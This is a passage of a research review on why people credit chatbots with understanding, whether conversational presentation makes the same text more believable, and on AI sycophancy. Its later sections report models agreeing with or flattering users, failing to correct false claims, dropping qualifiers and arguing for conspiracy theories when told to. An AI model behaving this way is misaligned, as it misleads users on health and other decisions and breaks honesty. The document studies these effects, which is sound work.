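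Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, distinguishes ironic from unironic attributions of mental states. An attribution is ironic when people don't mean it literally, as when they say that a character in a novel is jealous, and unironic when they would stand by it if asked. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, clearly meant it literally when he announced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious. He sought a lawyer for it, and Google later dismissed him. Most people take no such risks for a chatbot, and Shevlin suspects that many couldn't say how seriously they mean what they say about it.

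### Why fluency looks like understanding

Among people, a fluent and relevant answer is good evidence of understanding. Suppose nine in ten people who understand drug interactions could give a fluent, relevant reply to the patient's remark about taking ibuprofen once a week, but only one in twenty of the others could. If she starts out 50% confident that a stranger understands the subject, such a reply should make her about 95% confident. But if a program would produce such a reply nine times in ten whether or not it understood the subject, the reply should leave her confidence unchanged at 50%. The numbers are invented to illustrate how a sensible habit can mislead someone who applies it to a new kind of source.

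Magnus made a similar point about style and knowledge, but understanding differs from knowledge because a listener can understand a question without knowing the answer. Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that the test of understanding is whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it hears, not whether it can keep a conversation going. ELIZA failed this test because it threw away nearly everything its users typed. Current chatbots often pass it, as when one correctly concludes from the patient's remark that "it" means ibuprofen and writes about weekly rather than daily use.

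A relevant reply is evidence that a chatbot has processed the user's question well, but it is much weaker evidence that a medical claim in the reply is right. This gap matters less with a pharmacist, who will usually say so if he understands a question but can't answer it. A chatbot may write an equally fluent reply whether or not it can answer correctly.

Weizenbaum saw the same danger in his own program, which kept conversations going by hiding what it had failed to understand. His 1967 paper describes a later version that could do arithmetic and was meant to show users when it didn't understand. When a user gave the radius of a ball as 10 and asked for its area, the program asked whether to treat the ball as a circle. The user said no, then agreed when the program suggested a sphere, and it printed 1256.6359. This sort of program is better for looking up a fact, even though the conversation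 is clumsier.

People often see a mind in a chatbot because of features that don't matter to someone looking something up. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which a chatbot's emotional expression and reflections on itself affected judgments of consciousness more than its apparent knowledge did. The same feature made some respondents more inclined to see consciousness and others less. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* gives "I might be wrong" as an example of a phrase that strengthens the impression of an inner life. This is awkward for designers, because an honest warning about uncertainty may also make the program seem more like a person.

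### Predicting a system by treating it as a believer

Treating something as having beliefs can be useful even if it has none. Dennett, an interpretationist, distinguished three ways of explaining and predicting behaviour. Someone taking the physical stance looks at the causes that produce the behaviour. Someone taking the design stance asks what the thing is for, and someone taking the intentional stance treats it as an agent with beliefs and goals. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) use these stances to sort what people say about language models.

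Dennett's standard example is a chess computer. In principle, an engineer could predict its next move by tracing every electrical signal, but this would take far too long. A programmer who knows how the software scores positions could predict the move more quickly. An ordinary chess player can simply suppose that the computer wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen, and predict, usually correctly, that its next move will deal with the threat.

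The patient takes the intentional stance when she types "But I only take it once a week" and expects a reply about ibuprofen. The design stance is often better for predicting a chatbot's failures. Someone who remembers that the model produces likely text will expect it to write plausible references whether or not they exist, while someone who thinks of it as an honest assistant will be surprised by a made-up one. A careful user can switch between the two stances, much as someone playing against a chess program might treat it as an opponent but also exploit a known bug.

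Realists such as Jerry Fodor disagree with the interpretationists, holding that having beliefs also requires the right internal structure. A user who only wants to predict the next reply doesn't need to settle that dispute.

### Shevlin's three frameworks

Shevlin asks whether people who credit chatbots with mental states are saying something true, and whether it is appropriate to say it.

One common argument for the view that chatbots are "mindless machines" is that a language model is "just" predicting the next word, which leaves nothing for beliefs to explain. Shevlin replies that the same reasoning would rule out human minds. He borrows an idea from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that an information-processing system can be described at several levels at once. For example, the human sense of temperature has the purpose of detecting when it is too hot or too cold. It also follows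 a procedure, comparing signals from warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive nerve cells, and has a physical basis in the nerves, spinal cord and brain. None of these descriptions makes the others redundant. Likewise, describing a language model as predicting the next word doesn't by itself rule out describing it as having beliefs.

Shevlin thinks the argument works better against some mental states than others. Concepts such as nausea and mental imagery are "deep", because they refer to particular internal mechanisms as well as to behaviour. People who report having no mental images can still work out how an object would look if they turned it round, but we say they do this without imagery rather than with another kind of imagery. Belief is a "shallow" concept, because we ascribe beliefs mostly by what someone does. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra compared asking whether computers think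 to asking whether submarines swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and engineers learn nothing from the difference.

The distinction between deep and shallow is useful for someone reading a chatbot's answer. A patient could naturally respond to the same reply with "It knows that ibuprofen is an NSAID" and "It is worried about my kidneys." The first may be a fair description of how the model behaves, but the second almost certainly isn't.

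On the "roleplay" view, which is close to Mallory's account of make-believe, crediting a chatbot with beliefs is false but appropriate, as it is with a character in a play. Shevlin doubts this view for two reasons. First, readers of a novel easily remember that its characters aren't real, but companies design many chatbots to sound human, with first-person pronouns and emotional language, so users have to keep resisting the effect. Second, we can predict what a character in a play will do because a real author or actor has real intentions. If nobody is behind the chatbot's role, something else has to explain why the same method of prediction works.

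A defender can answer, with Farrell and Shalizi, that a chatbot's output comes from the people who wrote its training text. Shevlin compares this to a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a drawing after seeing only a fragment of the rest, and the result can be striking even though no single person planned it. He thinks the comparison suits a model before its final training, when its voice and personality vary, better than a finished assistant, which keeps a steady character and takes account of new pictures and web pages. But the company deliberately gave the assistant that character, so human work may explain more of it than he allows.

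Shevlin finds a third view more promising, on which language models are "minimal cognitive agents" with something like beliefs and desires, and perhaps little else. He treats belief as varying in degree along several dimensions, such as how well a state responds to evidence and how widely it affects other reasoning. A chess computer's "beliefs" cover only chess, while a language model's cover nearly everything people write about. Even so, Shevlin would not take a chatbot's statements about itself at face value. When Anthropic had a version of Claude run a small shop in its offices, the model offered to deliver goods in person, wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie".

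### Surveys of attributed consciousness

Most surveys have been about consciousness, which is different from understanding. A cat, for example, is presumably conscious but understands nothing about drug interactions. Still, the surveys show how readily people see a mind in a chatbot.

The best-known survey is by the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming, who questioned 300 US residents about ChatGPT. Two-thirds credited it with some degree of consciousness, according to the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024), which quotes Colombatto as saying that AI consciousness "is already a reality" for most of the public. The survey's scale doesn't support so strong a claim. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) uses the same scale, which runs from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences")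 to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). Someone who answers 2 hasn't ruled consciousness out, but hardly believes ChatGPT is conscious. The researchers also say that laypeople don't understand consciousness as a psychologist or neuroscientist would, according to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*.

People who used ChatGPT more also credited it with more consciousness. Colombatto takes this to show that conversing with a chatbot leads people to see it as conscious, but people who already find chatbots lifelike may also enjoy them more and so use them more.

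Surveys elsewhere have had similar results. In Poland, *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* asked 1,736 people to rate ChatGPT's consciousness from 1 to 100, and 74% credited it with at least minimal consciousness. Older and more educated respondents were slightly more sceptical. Shevlin describes a 2025 survey by the Collective Intelligence Project that asked more than 3,000 people in 70 countries a more direct question. About a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. That is a large share, but it could include people who believed it only briefly. Arabic speakers were much more sceptical than average, and southern Europeans were more open to the idea.

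Researchers get different answers when they ask about intelligence. Colombatto and colleagues asked people to rate ChatGPT on ten abilities, such as planning, reasoning and remembering, and on ten experiences, such as fear, guilt and relief. They treat the two kinds of attribution as distinct. The intelligence ratings are more relevant to looking something up, though how either kind of attribution affects trust is a separate question.

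### Twelve thousand metaphors

Cheng and colleagues asked people for metaphors instead of asking them about minds. In 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked about 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like…". They removed answers that seemed to be written by AI, then sorted the remaining 11,790 metaphors into 20 groups using software and their own judgment.

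| AI is like… | Share of metaphors |
|---|---|
| a tool, such as a calculator or Swiss Army knife | 10% |
| a brain | 10% |
| a search engine | 9% |
| an assistant | 8% |
| a library or encyclopedia | 5% |
| a teacher | 3% |
| a friend | 2% |

Search engines and libraries account for about 14% of the metaphors for AI, and assistants, teachers and friends for about 13%. The public seems as divided as the philosophers, and some individuals are divided too. One person who compared AI to a search engine wrote that it was as if Google "pretended to be a human" and gave the top answers instead of links. Another compared it to a librarian who can recite every book on the shelves, which the researchers classified as a library metaphor.

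Cheng and colleagues measured how human-like each metaphor made AI sound by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "He is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "It is a teacher", so "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like. By this measure, implied human-likeness rose 34% over the period. People compared AI more often to teachers, friends and assistants, and less often to computers and search engines. The metaphors also became 41% warmer, but the competence they implied fell by 8%, so people were not simply becoming more impressed with AI.

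These figures concern AI in general and end in August 2024. The measure also doesn't distinguish sincere comparisons from convenient ones. Someone who calls AI an assistant may mean only that it does what she asks. But the trend doesn't fit the idea that people would see chatbots as plain software once the novelty wore off.

### Machines, tools and companions

Surveys can't show what causes people to see a mind in a chatbot, so Chen and colleagues tried to change how people saw it. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 Americans without expertise in AI to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes, or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they predict the next word. Another presented them as tools and gave tips for using them. The third presented them as companions, and compared a conversation with a language model to one with "a close friend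 who truly cares about you", according to an earlier report of the experiment, *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*.

Participants then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly). The researchers sorted the 40 things into three groups by how their ratings correlated.

| Capacities | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
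| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as getting hungry | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the first two ratings by about half a point each. The machine and tool videos made no clear difference to any of the ratings, so explaining next-word prediction didn't make people see less of a mind. The companion video's effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities it had mentioned, which suggests that viewers weren't all just repeating what they had heard.

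In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and 10 of the capacities. The companion video had much the same effect. Ratings for cognitive capacities fell to 5.22, from 5.58 for the same items nine months earlier. Perhaps people had become more familiar with chatbots' faults. The researchers had also changed their screening to ask how often participants used language models instead of how much they knew about AI, which could account for some of the drop.

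The 10 capacities included "knowing things" in the cognitive group, and "holding beliefs" and "having thoughts" in the emotional group, which averaged only 2.19. Taken literally, this is strange, because most philosophers think that knowing something requires believing it. People probably use "know" loosely for chatbots, as they might say that a satnav knows the way. If so, a high rating for knowledge doesn't show that people see the chatbot as someone who tells them things.

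Participants in the second experiment also answered eight factual questions with the help of Theta, the imaginary chatbot from Kim and colleagues' study. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. In one answer, for instance, Theta stated that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then mentioned a complete ban on diving there.

The videos had little effect on how much people relied on Theta. Participants gave the same answer as Theta between 74% and 77% of the time, whichever video they had seen. Overall, they agreed with 85% of its consistent answers and 62% of its inconsistent ones. The gap was wider in the group that had watched the machine video, which agreed with 87% and 57%. A five-minute video could therefore change what people said about the chatbot's mind without much changing how they used its answers, except when the answers contradicted themselves.

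Using Theta also seems to have made people less impressed with language models. Among participants who had watched the companion or tool video, those who had already done the questions rated the models' cognitive capacities lower than those who hadn't. But Theta was an unusually bad chatbot, so a better one might have had the opposite effect.

### What attribution can show

None of this is evidence that chatbots understand anything. *AI models as consciousness attributors* distinguishes whether a system is conscious from whether people say it is, and the same distinction applies to understanding. In the video experiments, participants in all four groups rated the same kind of system, but their ratings differed because of a video that had no effect on it. ELIZA convinced some of its users that it understood them with about 50 keywords. Success at hard problems is better evidence of understanding,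 and its value as evidence doesn't depend on whether people are impressed.

People were already polite to computers in the 1990s, so chatbots have probably strengthened an existing tendency to credit machines with understanding rather than created one. The impression of being understood is better founded with books and other printed material. A patient who feels that a leaflet's writer understood her worries may well be right, because a person wrote it with patients like her in mind.

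But a mistaken attribution can still change how someone uses an answer. Weizenbaum noticed that people defend their picture of whoever they are talking to. When a reply makes little sense, they look for a clever reason behind it, and may even come to think more highly of their partner. They conclude that he is "not, after all, as smart as I thought" only after making too many of these excuses. The machine video may have made people less willing to make them, which would explain why its viewers judged Theta's contradictions more harshly. This is only a guess, since the experiment didn't record why anyone rejected an answer.

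A chatbot might tell a user in one paragraph that ibuprofen once a week is fine for a patient on lisinopril, and in the next that nobody on lisinopril should take it. If a pharmacist had said both things, she would be right to look for a way to reconcile them. Perhaps he meant that nobody should take it daily, and she could ask him. If she interprets the chatbot the same way, she may invent a sensible position that nothing in its training or sources supports, and dismiss one of the few signs of error she can see.

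## Whether conversation makes the same content more believable

A patient who explains away a chatbot's contradiction might have caught the same contradiction in a leaflet. We can't tell from ordinary use, because chatbots and other sources give people different text. In *Trusting the Search* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024), 21 people looked up health questions with both ChatGPT and Google, and they trusted ChatGPT's information more. The conversation may have persuaded them, or ChatGPT's answers may just have been clearer than the pages they found.

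Researchers can separate these explanations by giving everyone the same text and changing only its presentation. Believing the text more in one presentation than another isn't always a mistake, since it can be sensible to believe a sentence more in an encyclopedia than on an unknown website. The more informative experiments therefore include false versions of the text and measure how well people tell them from the true ones.

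### A page, a typed reply and a voice

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two such experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, 556 people in the UK read or heard answers to six questions, such as how many bones the human body has and what to do on meeting a wolf. One group saw screenshots of Wikipedia, another watched videos of ChatGPT typing the answers, and a third watched videos of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, speaking them. Each person got three accurate answers and three with two to four errors. Some errors were contradictions that anyone could spot without knowing the subject, such as advice to make loud noises near a wolf so as not to be noticed.

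Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was. The table gives the effects as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that one factor explains, after excluding the variation explained by the other factors.

| Effect on credibility ratings | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer was accurate | 0.22 | 0.06 |
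| How it was presented | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| How far presentation changed the gap between accurate and inaccurate answers | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Accuracy mattered about twice as much as presentation in both experiments. The effect on people's ability to tell good answers from bad ones was real but small.

In the second experiment, which used four of the questions, some participants saw versions without the names Wikipedia, ChatGPT and Alexa. Removing the names made no detectable difference, so people weren't just reacting to a famous brand.

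The results are clearest for the voice assistant. In both experiments, people found its answers more credible than the encyclopedia's and were worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones. With the typed chatbot, they were significantly worse at this than with the encyclopedia in the second experiment (p = 0.029) but not in the first (p = 0.21). The evidence that typed conversation makes errors harder to spot is therefore weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

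When Anderl and colleagues asked how trustworthy each kind of source was in general, people ranked online encyclopedias first, yet they found the same text less credible when it appeared in one. In interviews and a focus group with 14 people for *Do We Trust ChatGPT as much as Google Search and Wikipedia?*, Jung, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that some trusted ChatGPT less than the older sources. But people can be wary of chatbots in general without applying that caution to the answer in front of them, so a notice saying "chatbots can make mistakes" may not be enough.

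### Whether errors are easier to spot on a still page

A more mundane explanation is that errors are harder to catch in conversation. Someone reading a page can go back a sentence and notice that it contradicts the next one, but a listener can't, and someone watching a chatbot's reply appear has to follow at its pace. If this is the whole explanation, the effect should disappear once the reply is complete and the user can reread it.

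Anderl and colleagues think conversation also plays a part. In the first experiment, people who watched ChatGPT type felt more as if they were dealing with an intelligent being (3.7 out of 7) than people who read the Wikipedia page (2.5). People who felt this more strongly also found the answers more credible. But the researchers didn't vary this feeling separately, so it may not be what made the answers more credible.

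A newer experiment used still images instead. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people four health texts in Polish. Depending on the group, the texts appeared as online articles, conversations with ChatGPT or forum posts. Two of the texts were false. One promoted urine as a treatment, and the other claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. Participants rated each text's credibility from 1 to 5.

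| Format | True texts | False texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| Conversation with ChatGPT | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Discussion forum | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The format made no significant difference to how credible people found the true texts, but they found the false ones more credible in a conversation with ChatGPT than in an article. Since everyone could reread all the texts, a moving display can't be the whole explanation. The experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of conversation, because the articles came with a photograph and sharing buttons, and the forum posts with a username that suggested medical expertise. With only two false texts, the result could also depend on their topics, urine and blood pressure.

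It is hard to use these experiments to set chatbots apart, because the false claims gained even more credibility in the forum format than in the ChatGPT format. People were reading health forums, often through a search engine, long before they had chatbots. If conversation is the cause, people talking to each other online produce the effect too.

Differences in style between chatbots also seem to affect trust. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which the more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when it gave them misinformation.

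To keep the text identical, Anderl and colleagues had participants watch somebody else's exchange rather than talk to the chatbot themselves. The researchers expect real conversation to have a stronger effect. They may be right, but a real user could also ask why loud noises would stop a wolf from noticing her, and the chatbot might correct itself.

Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, presented the same five facts in favour of recycling or public transport through an essay, a chatbot or a text-based game. Afterwards, 79% of the chatbot group said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29% of the essay group. Trust in the information was only slightly higher with the chatbot (3.64 out of 5, against 3.50), a difference that means little with 14 people in each of these two groups.

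Even here, the content wasn't quite the same. One of the five facts was that switching to public transport can cut a person's transport emissions by "up to 50%", but in a sample conversation the chatbot wrote that it "actually cuts your transport emissions by 50%". Leaving out "up to" presents the largest possible cut as a certain one. If chatbots often drop such qualifications, people may find them more convincing partly because their claims are stronger.

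### Whether people who see a mind take more advice

If conversation makes a chatbot more believable by making it seem like someone, people who see more of a mind in it should follow its advice more. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming tested this in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. Their 410 American participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw advice they believed came from ChatGPT, and they could then change their answer. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants themselves.

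When the advice disagreed with them, people switched 58% of the time. Those who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence switched more often, while those who credited it with more capacity for experiences such as fear or happiness switched slightly less often. People who believed ChatGPT was conscious were more likely to say they trusted it in general, but they were no more willing to take its advice. As with the encyclopedias, stated trust was a poor predictor of behavior.

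These are correlations, so they don't show that seeing intelligence in a chatbot makes people follow it. People who already rely on chatbots may come to think of them as intelligent. But the tool view would predict this pattern. Someone who thinks a calculator is good at sums will use its answers, and would probably trust it less if she thought it had moods. The companion video that Chen and colleagues showed also raised viewers' opinion of chatbots' minds without making them rely more on the answers.

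One survey seems at first to show the opposite. *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) compared 113 Americans who used both ChatGPT and Google daily with 60 who used only Google daily. On a five-point scale, the daily users of both agreed more strongly that ChatGPT was trustworthy (4.3 against 3.5) and had human-like qualities (4.0 against 3.0). They were also more inclined to agree that they would prefer ChatGPT because it is human-like "despite incorrect or misleading information".

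Both findings can be right, because "human-like" covers reasoning as well as feeling, and Colombatto and colleagues' results suggest that taking advice is associated with perceived reasoning rather than perceived feeling. The survey can't show whether human-likeness leads to trust, whether frequent use leads to both, or whether people who say they would accept errors would do so. They risk nothing by agreeing with a survey statement, but may be harmed if they take ibuprofen on a chatbot's mistaken advice.

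### Conversation or more facts

Studies of persuasion have much larger samples, and some compare a conversation directly with a fixed text. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with language models told to persuade them. Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with its GPT-4.5. With both models, the message moved people by about 7 points on a 100-point scale and the conversation by about 10.

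But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and could include many more facts. The models were most persuasive when told to supply information, and across persuasion strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, 10 to 12 extra claims would account for the entire advantage of conversation. This estimate is rough because the 0.3 figure comes from comparing strategies that also differed in other ways.

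A later experiment, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), kept the conversation but changed the amount of text. The models normally wrote almost 300 words per reply and persuaded people better than elite debaters did. The researchers then made the models write about 50 words at a time and wait about a minute and a half before each reply, as the debaters had. The conversations had as many turns as before, but the models' effect fell from about 14 points to about 10, the same as that of coached debaters. Interaction alone therefore doesn't explain the models' advantage over people. Because the restriction also slowed the models down, we can't attribute the whole drop to the shorter replies containing fewer facts.

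The restricted models still moved people by 10 points with only about 330 words per conversation (6.4 turns of 51 words). A 200-word message in the earlier study moved people by 7 points, so interaction may add something beyond the facts. But the two studies used different models and issues, and the conversations were longer than the message.

In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave them evidence against it. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. In 2026 the journal *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, about errors in the study's screening and public data. It says the researchers reported that their corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical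 significance and substantive size. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

The finding seems sound, but it doesn't show that conversation works better than a leaflet, because the comparison group also talked to a chatbot, about something unrelated. Other studies come closer:

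- After the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* compared a conversation about the conspiracy theories with two alternatives, an irrelevant conversation and a fact sheet. Belief was lower after the relevant conversation, by 0.38 standard deviations. This figure combines the two alternatives, so it doesn't show how much better the conversation did than the fact sheet.
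- *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations answering people's own claims of election fraud reduced their confidence more than a simple statement that the claim was wrong. But a bare denial contains hardly any facts.
- In three countries, *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) tested a chatbot, a static text and a set of links. Only the chatbot significantly improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones, and only by 0.10 standard deviations, against 0.04 for the text. The gap between them is too small to rule out chance. All three made people less willing to share false claims, by almost the same amount.

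It may also matter little whether people think they are talking to a person or an AI. Dolan (2025) reports an experiment in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* in which the conversations worked equally well either way. The psychologist Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that dialogue has always persuaded better than broadcasting, and that language models only make it available on a larger scale.

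Conversation can also persuade people of falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told models to argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for a conspiracy theory found the model more informative and trusted AI more afterwards. Telling the model to use only accurate information made its case for the conspiracy much weaker. Being convinced by a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that its answer is true.

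### What would show a difference in kind

So far the experiments mostly suggest a difference of degree. The effects are small when the words stay the same, forum posts produce them too, and extra facts may explain much of the advantage in persuasion. An experimenter could test this by pairing each person who talks to a chatbot with someone who only reads the transcript. If both changed their minds equally, the facts would explain the persuasion. If the person who talked to the chatbot changed more, the cause would be either the exchange itself or how well the replies fitted that person's remarks.

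Even if people believed the same content much more in a conversation than on a page, that would show only that conversation has a large effect on belief. The two would differ in kind only if a conversation supported some conclusion that the same words on a page don't.

*Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* (2024) studied people deciding whether to eat at a restaurant. They reacted much more negatively to a missing grade when they learned about the restaurant in a conversation than when they read about it in a table, and they were more likely to remember that the grade was missing. People evidently expect a conversation partner to mention what matters.

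Suppose the patient tells a chatbot that she has kidney disease, and its reply about ibuprofen doesn't mention kidneys. She may conclude that her kidneys are not a problem, though she would have no reason to conclude this from a general web page with the same words. To find out whether she is right to, researchers would have to study chatbots instead of their users, and count how often a chatbot leaves out a serious risk after a user has told it the relevant fact. If this almost never happened, the omission would be some evidence that her kidneys are not a problem.

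## Whether the tool tends to agree with its user

A drug label's wording is fixed before the patient opens it, so it can't change to suit what she hopes to read. A chatbot composes its reply after processing her message, which often shows what she already believes. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tends to agree with its users or flatter them even when that makes its answers less accurate. If a chatbot is sycophantic, its agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

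### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, with human advisers. On 3,027 requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned 48% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had voted against the writer, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. This selection sets the human rate at zero, so the comparison exaggerates how much the models differ from an ordinary friend.

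Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real dispute of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how ratings differed between people who got agreement and people who got criticism.

| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
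|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | +43% | −21% |
| Own dispute, live conversation | +25% | −10% |

People rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the two experiments that measured trust in an AI, people also trusted the agreeable AI more and were 13% more inclined to return to it, even though it was less likely to correct them.

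None of the experiments included a neutral reply, because people often took neutral replies as agreement, so we can't tell how much the agreement raised people's opinion of themselves and how much the criticism lowered it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) suggests that sycophancy does harm partly by leaving people uncorrected. In that experiment, ordinary chats weakened people's initial leanings, while more sycophantic chats had no clear effect in either direction.

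In the second experiment, people thought better of a reply when it was labeled as written by a person, but a reply that agreed with them swayed their judgment about equally under either label. Flattery from a machine seems to work much as flattery from a person does, though the models flatter more readily than people do.

These were quarrels, where there is often no fact to look up. Sycophancy may affect factual beliefs too. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, cite research linking sycophantic models to more extreme attitudes and overconfidence. A source could have this effect without stating anything false if it supplied only evidence that fits what someone already thinks. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people try to discover a hidden rule. The paper predicted that feedback confirming people's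 guesses would raise their confidence more than feedback challenging those guesses, even among people who never found the rule.

People can recognise blatant sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic more than two standard deviations higher for sycophancy than the others. But Cheng and colleagues' participants often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair", and the more objective people thought an adviser was, the more its agreement swayed them.

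### How training can reward agreement

Developers often use people's judgments of which reply is better to train a second program, called a reward model, which gives each reply a score. In the usual method, the scores are meant to satisfy

probability that people prefer reply A to reply B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

The developers then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly, while limiting how far it departs from the original model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of this step, in which training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β × score) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The larger β is, the more the scores change the probabilities.

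In an example with invented numbers, a user has said something false, and the model can either agree or correct her. Raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time, so its score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training with β = 1 multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, and training with β = 5 multiplies them by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. A model that originally agreed 30% of the time would now agree 39% of the time with β = 1 and 76% with β = 5, so a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. If the model had originally agreed only 1% of the time, training with β = 5 would raise this to just 7%, so a model that reliably corrects people to begin with is much safer.

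Shapira and colleagues found in computational experiments that reward models often favoured agreement, and that this shifted the models' behaviour as predicted. They also cite OpenAI, which attributed a 2025 episode to giving too much weight to short-term signals of what users liked.

Other evidence suggests that human raters are less to blame for chatbots' tendency to agree. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human ratings. In the collection where raters most favoured agreement, they preferred the more agreeable of two replies 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. In the collection where they favoured it least, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference was often largest where the user was right, when there is nothing wrong with rewarding agreement. But in one collection,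 raters clearly favoured agreement with mistaken claims about morals and relationships.

Yang and colleagues tested three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. On all three tests, the models were at least 92% as sycophantic before training on preferences as after it. That training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. They attribute more of the sycophancy to earlier stages, including the one where a model learns from example conversations its developers chose.

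These findings are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' mathematics, which describes what happens if raters favour agreement, not how often they do. Large commercial models may also differ from the small ones that Yang and colleagues could examine. Developers can influence several of the likely causes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found one in the instructions for automated judges, which sometimes replace human raters. They asked a language model to write grading instructions for the value "social harmony", and the instructions it wrote rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

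### What the chatbot has stored about the user

In products with memory, the prompt may also contain a summary of what the user has revealed in past conversations. This can make an answer more useful. For example, a reply about ibuprofen should take account of a kidney problem that the user mentioned last month. But the summary may also show which answer the user would like.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked several models for personal advice, with and without a summary of each student. The summary raised the rate of overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT 5.1.

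Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test on 14 models, using 3,298 messages from invented users. They counted how often a model failed to challenge a claim that called for correction. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the message, raised this rate by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone wasn't responsible. A long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced the rate.

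Failure rates differed far more between models than they changed for any one model when a profile was added. Without a profile, they ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models close to zero. On average, the models failed to correct the user in 34% of cases when the message signalled little openness to disagreement and 14% when it signalled a lot.

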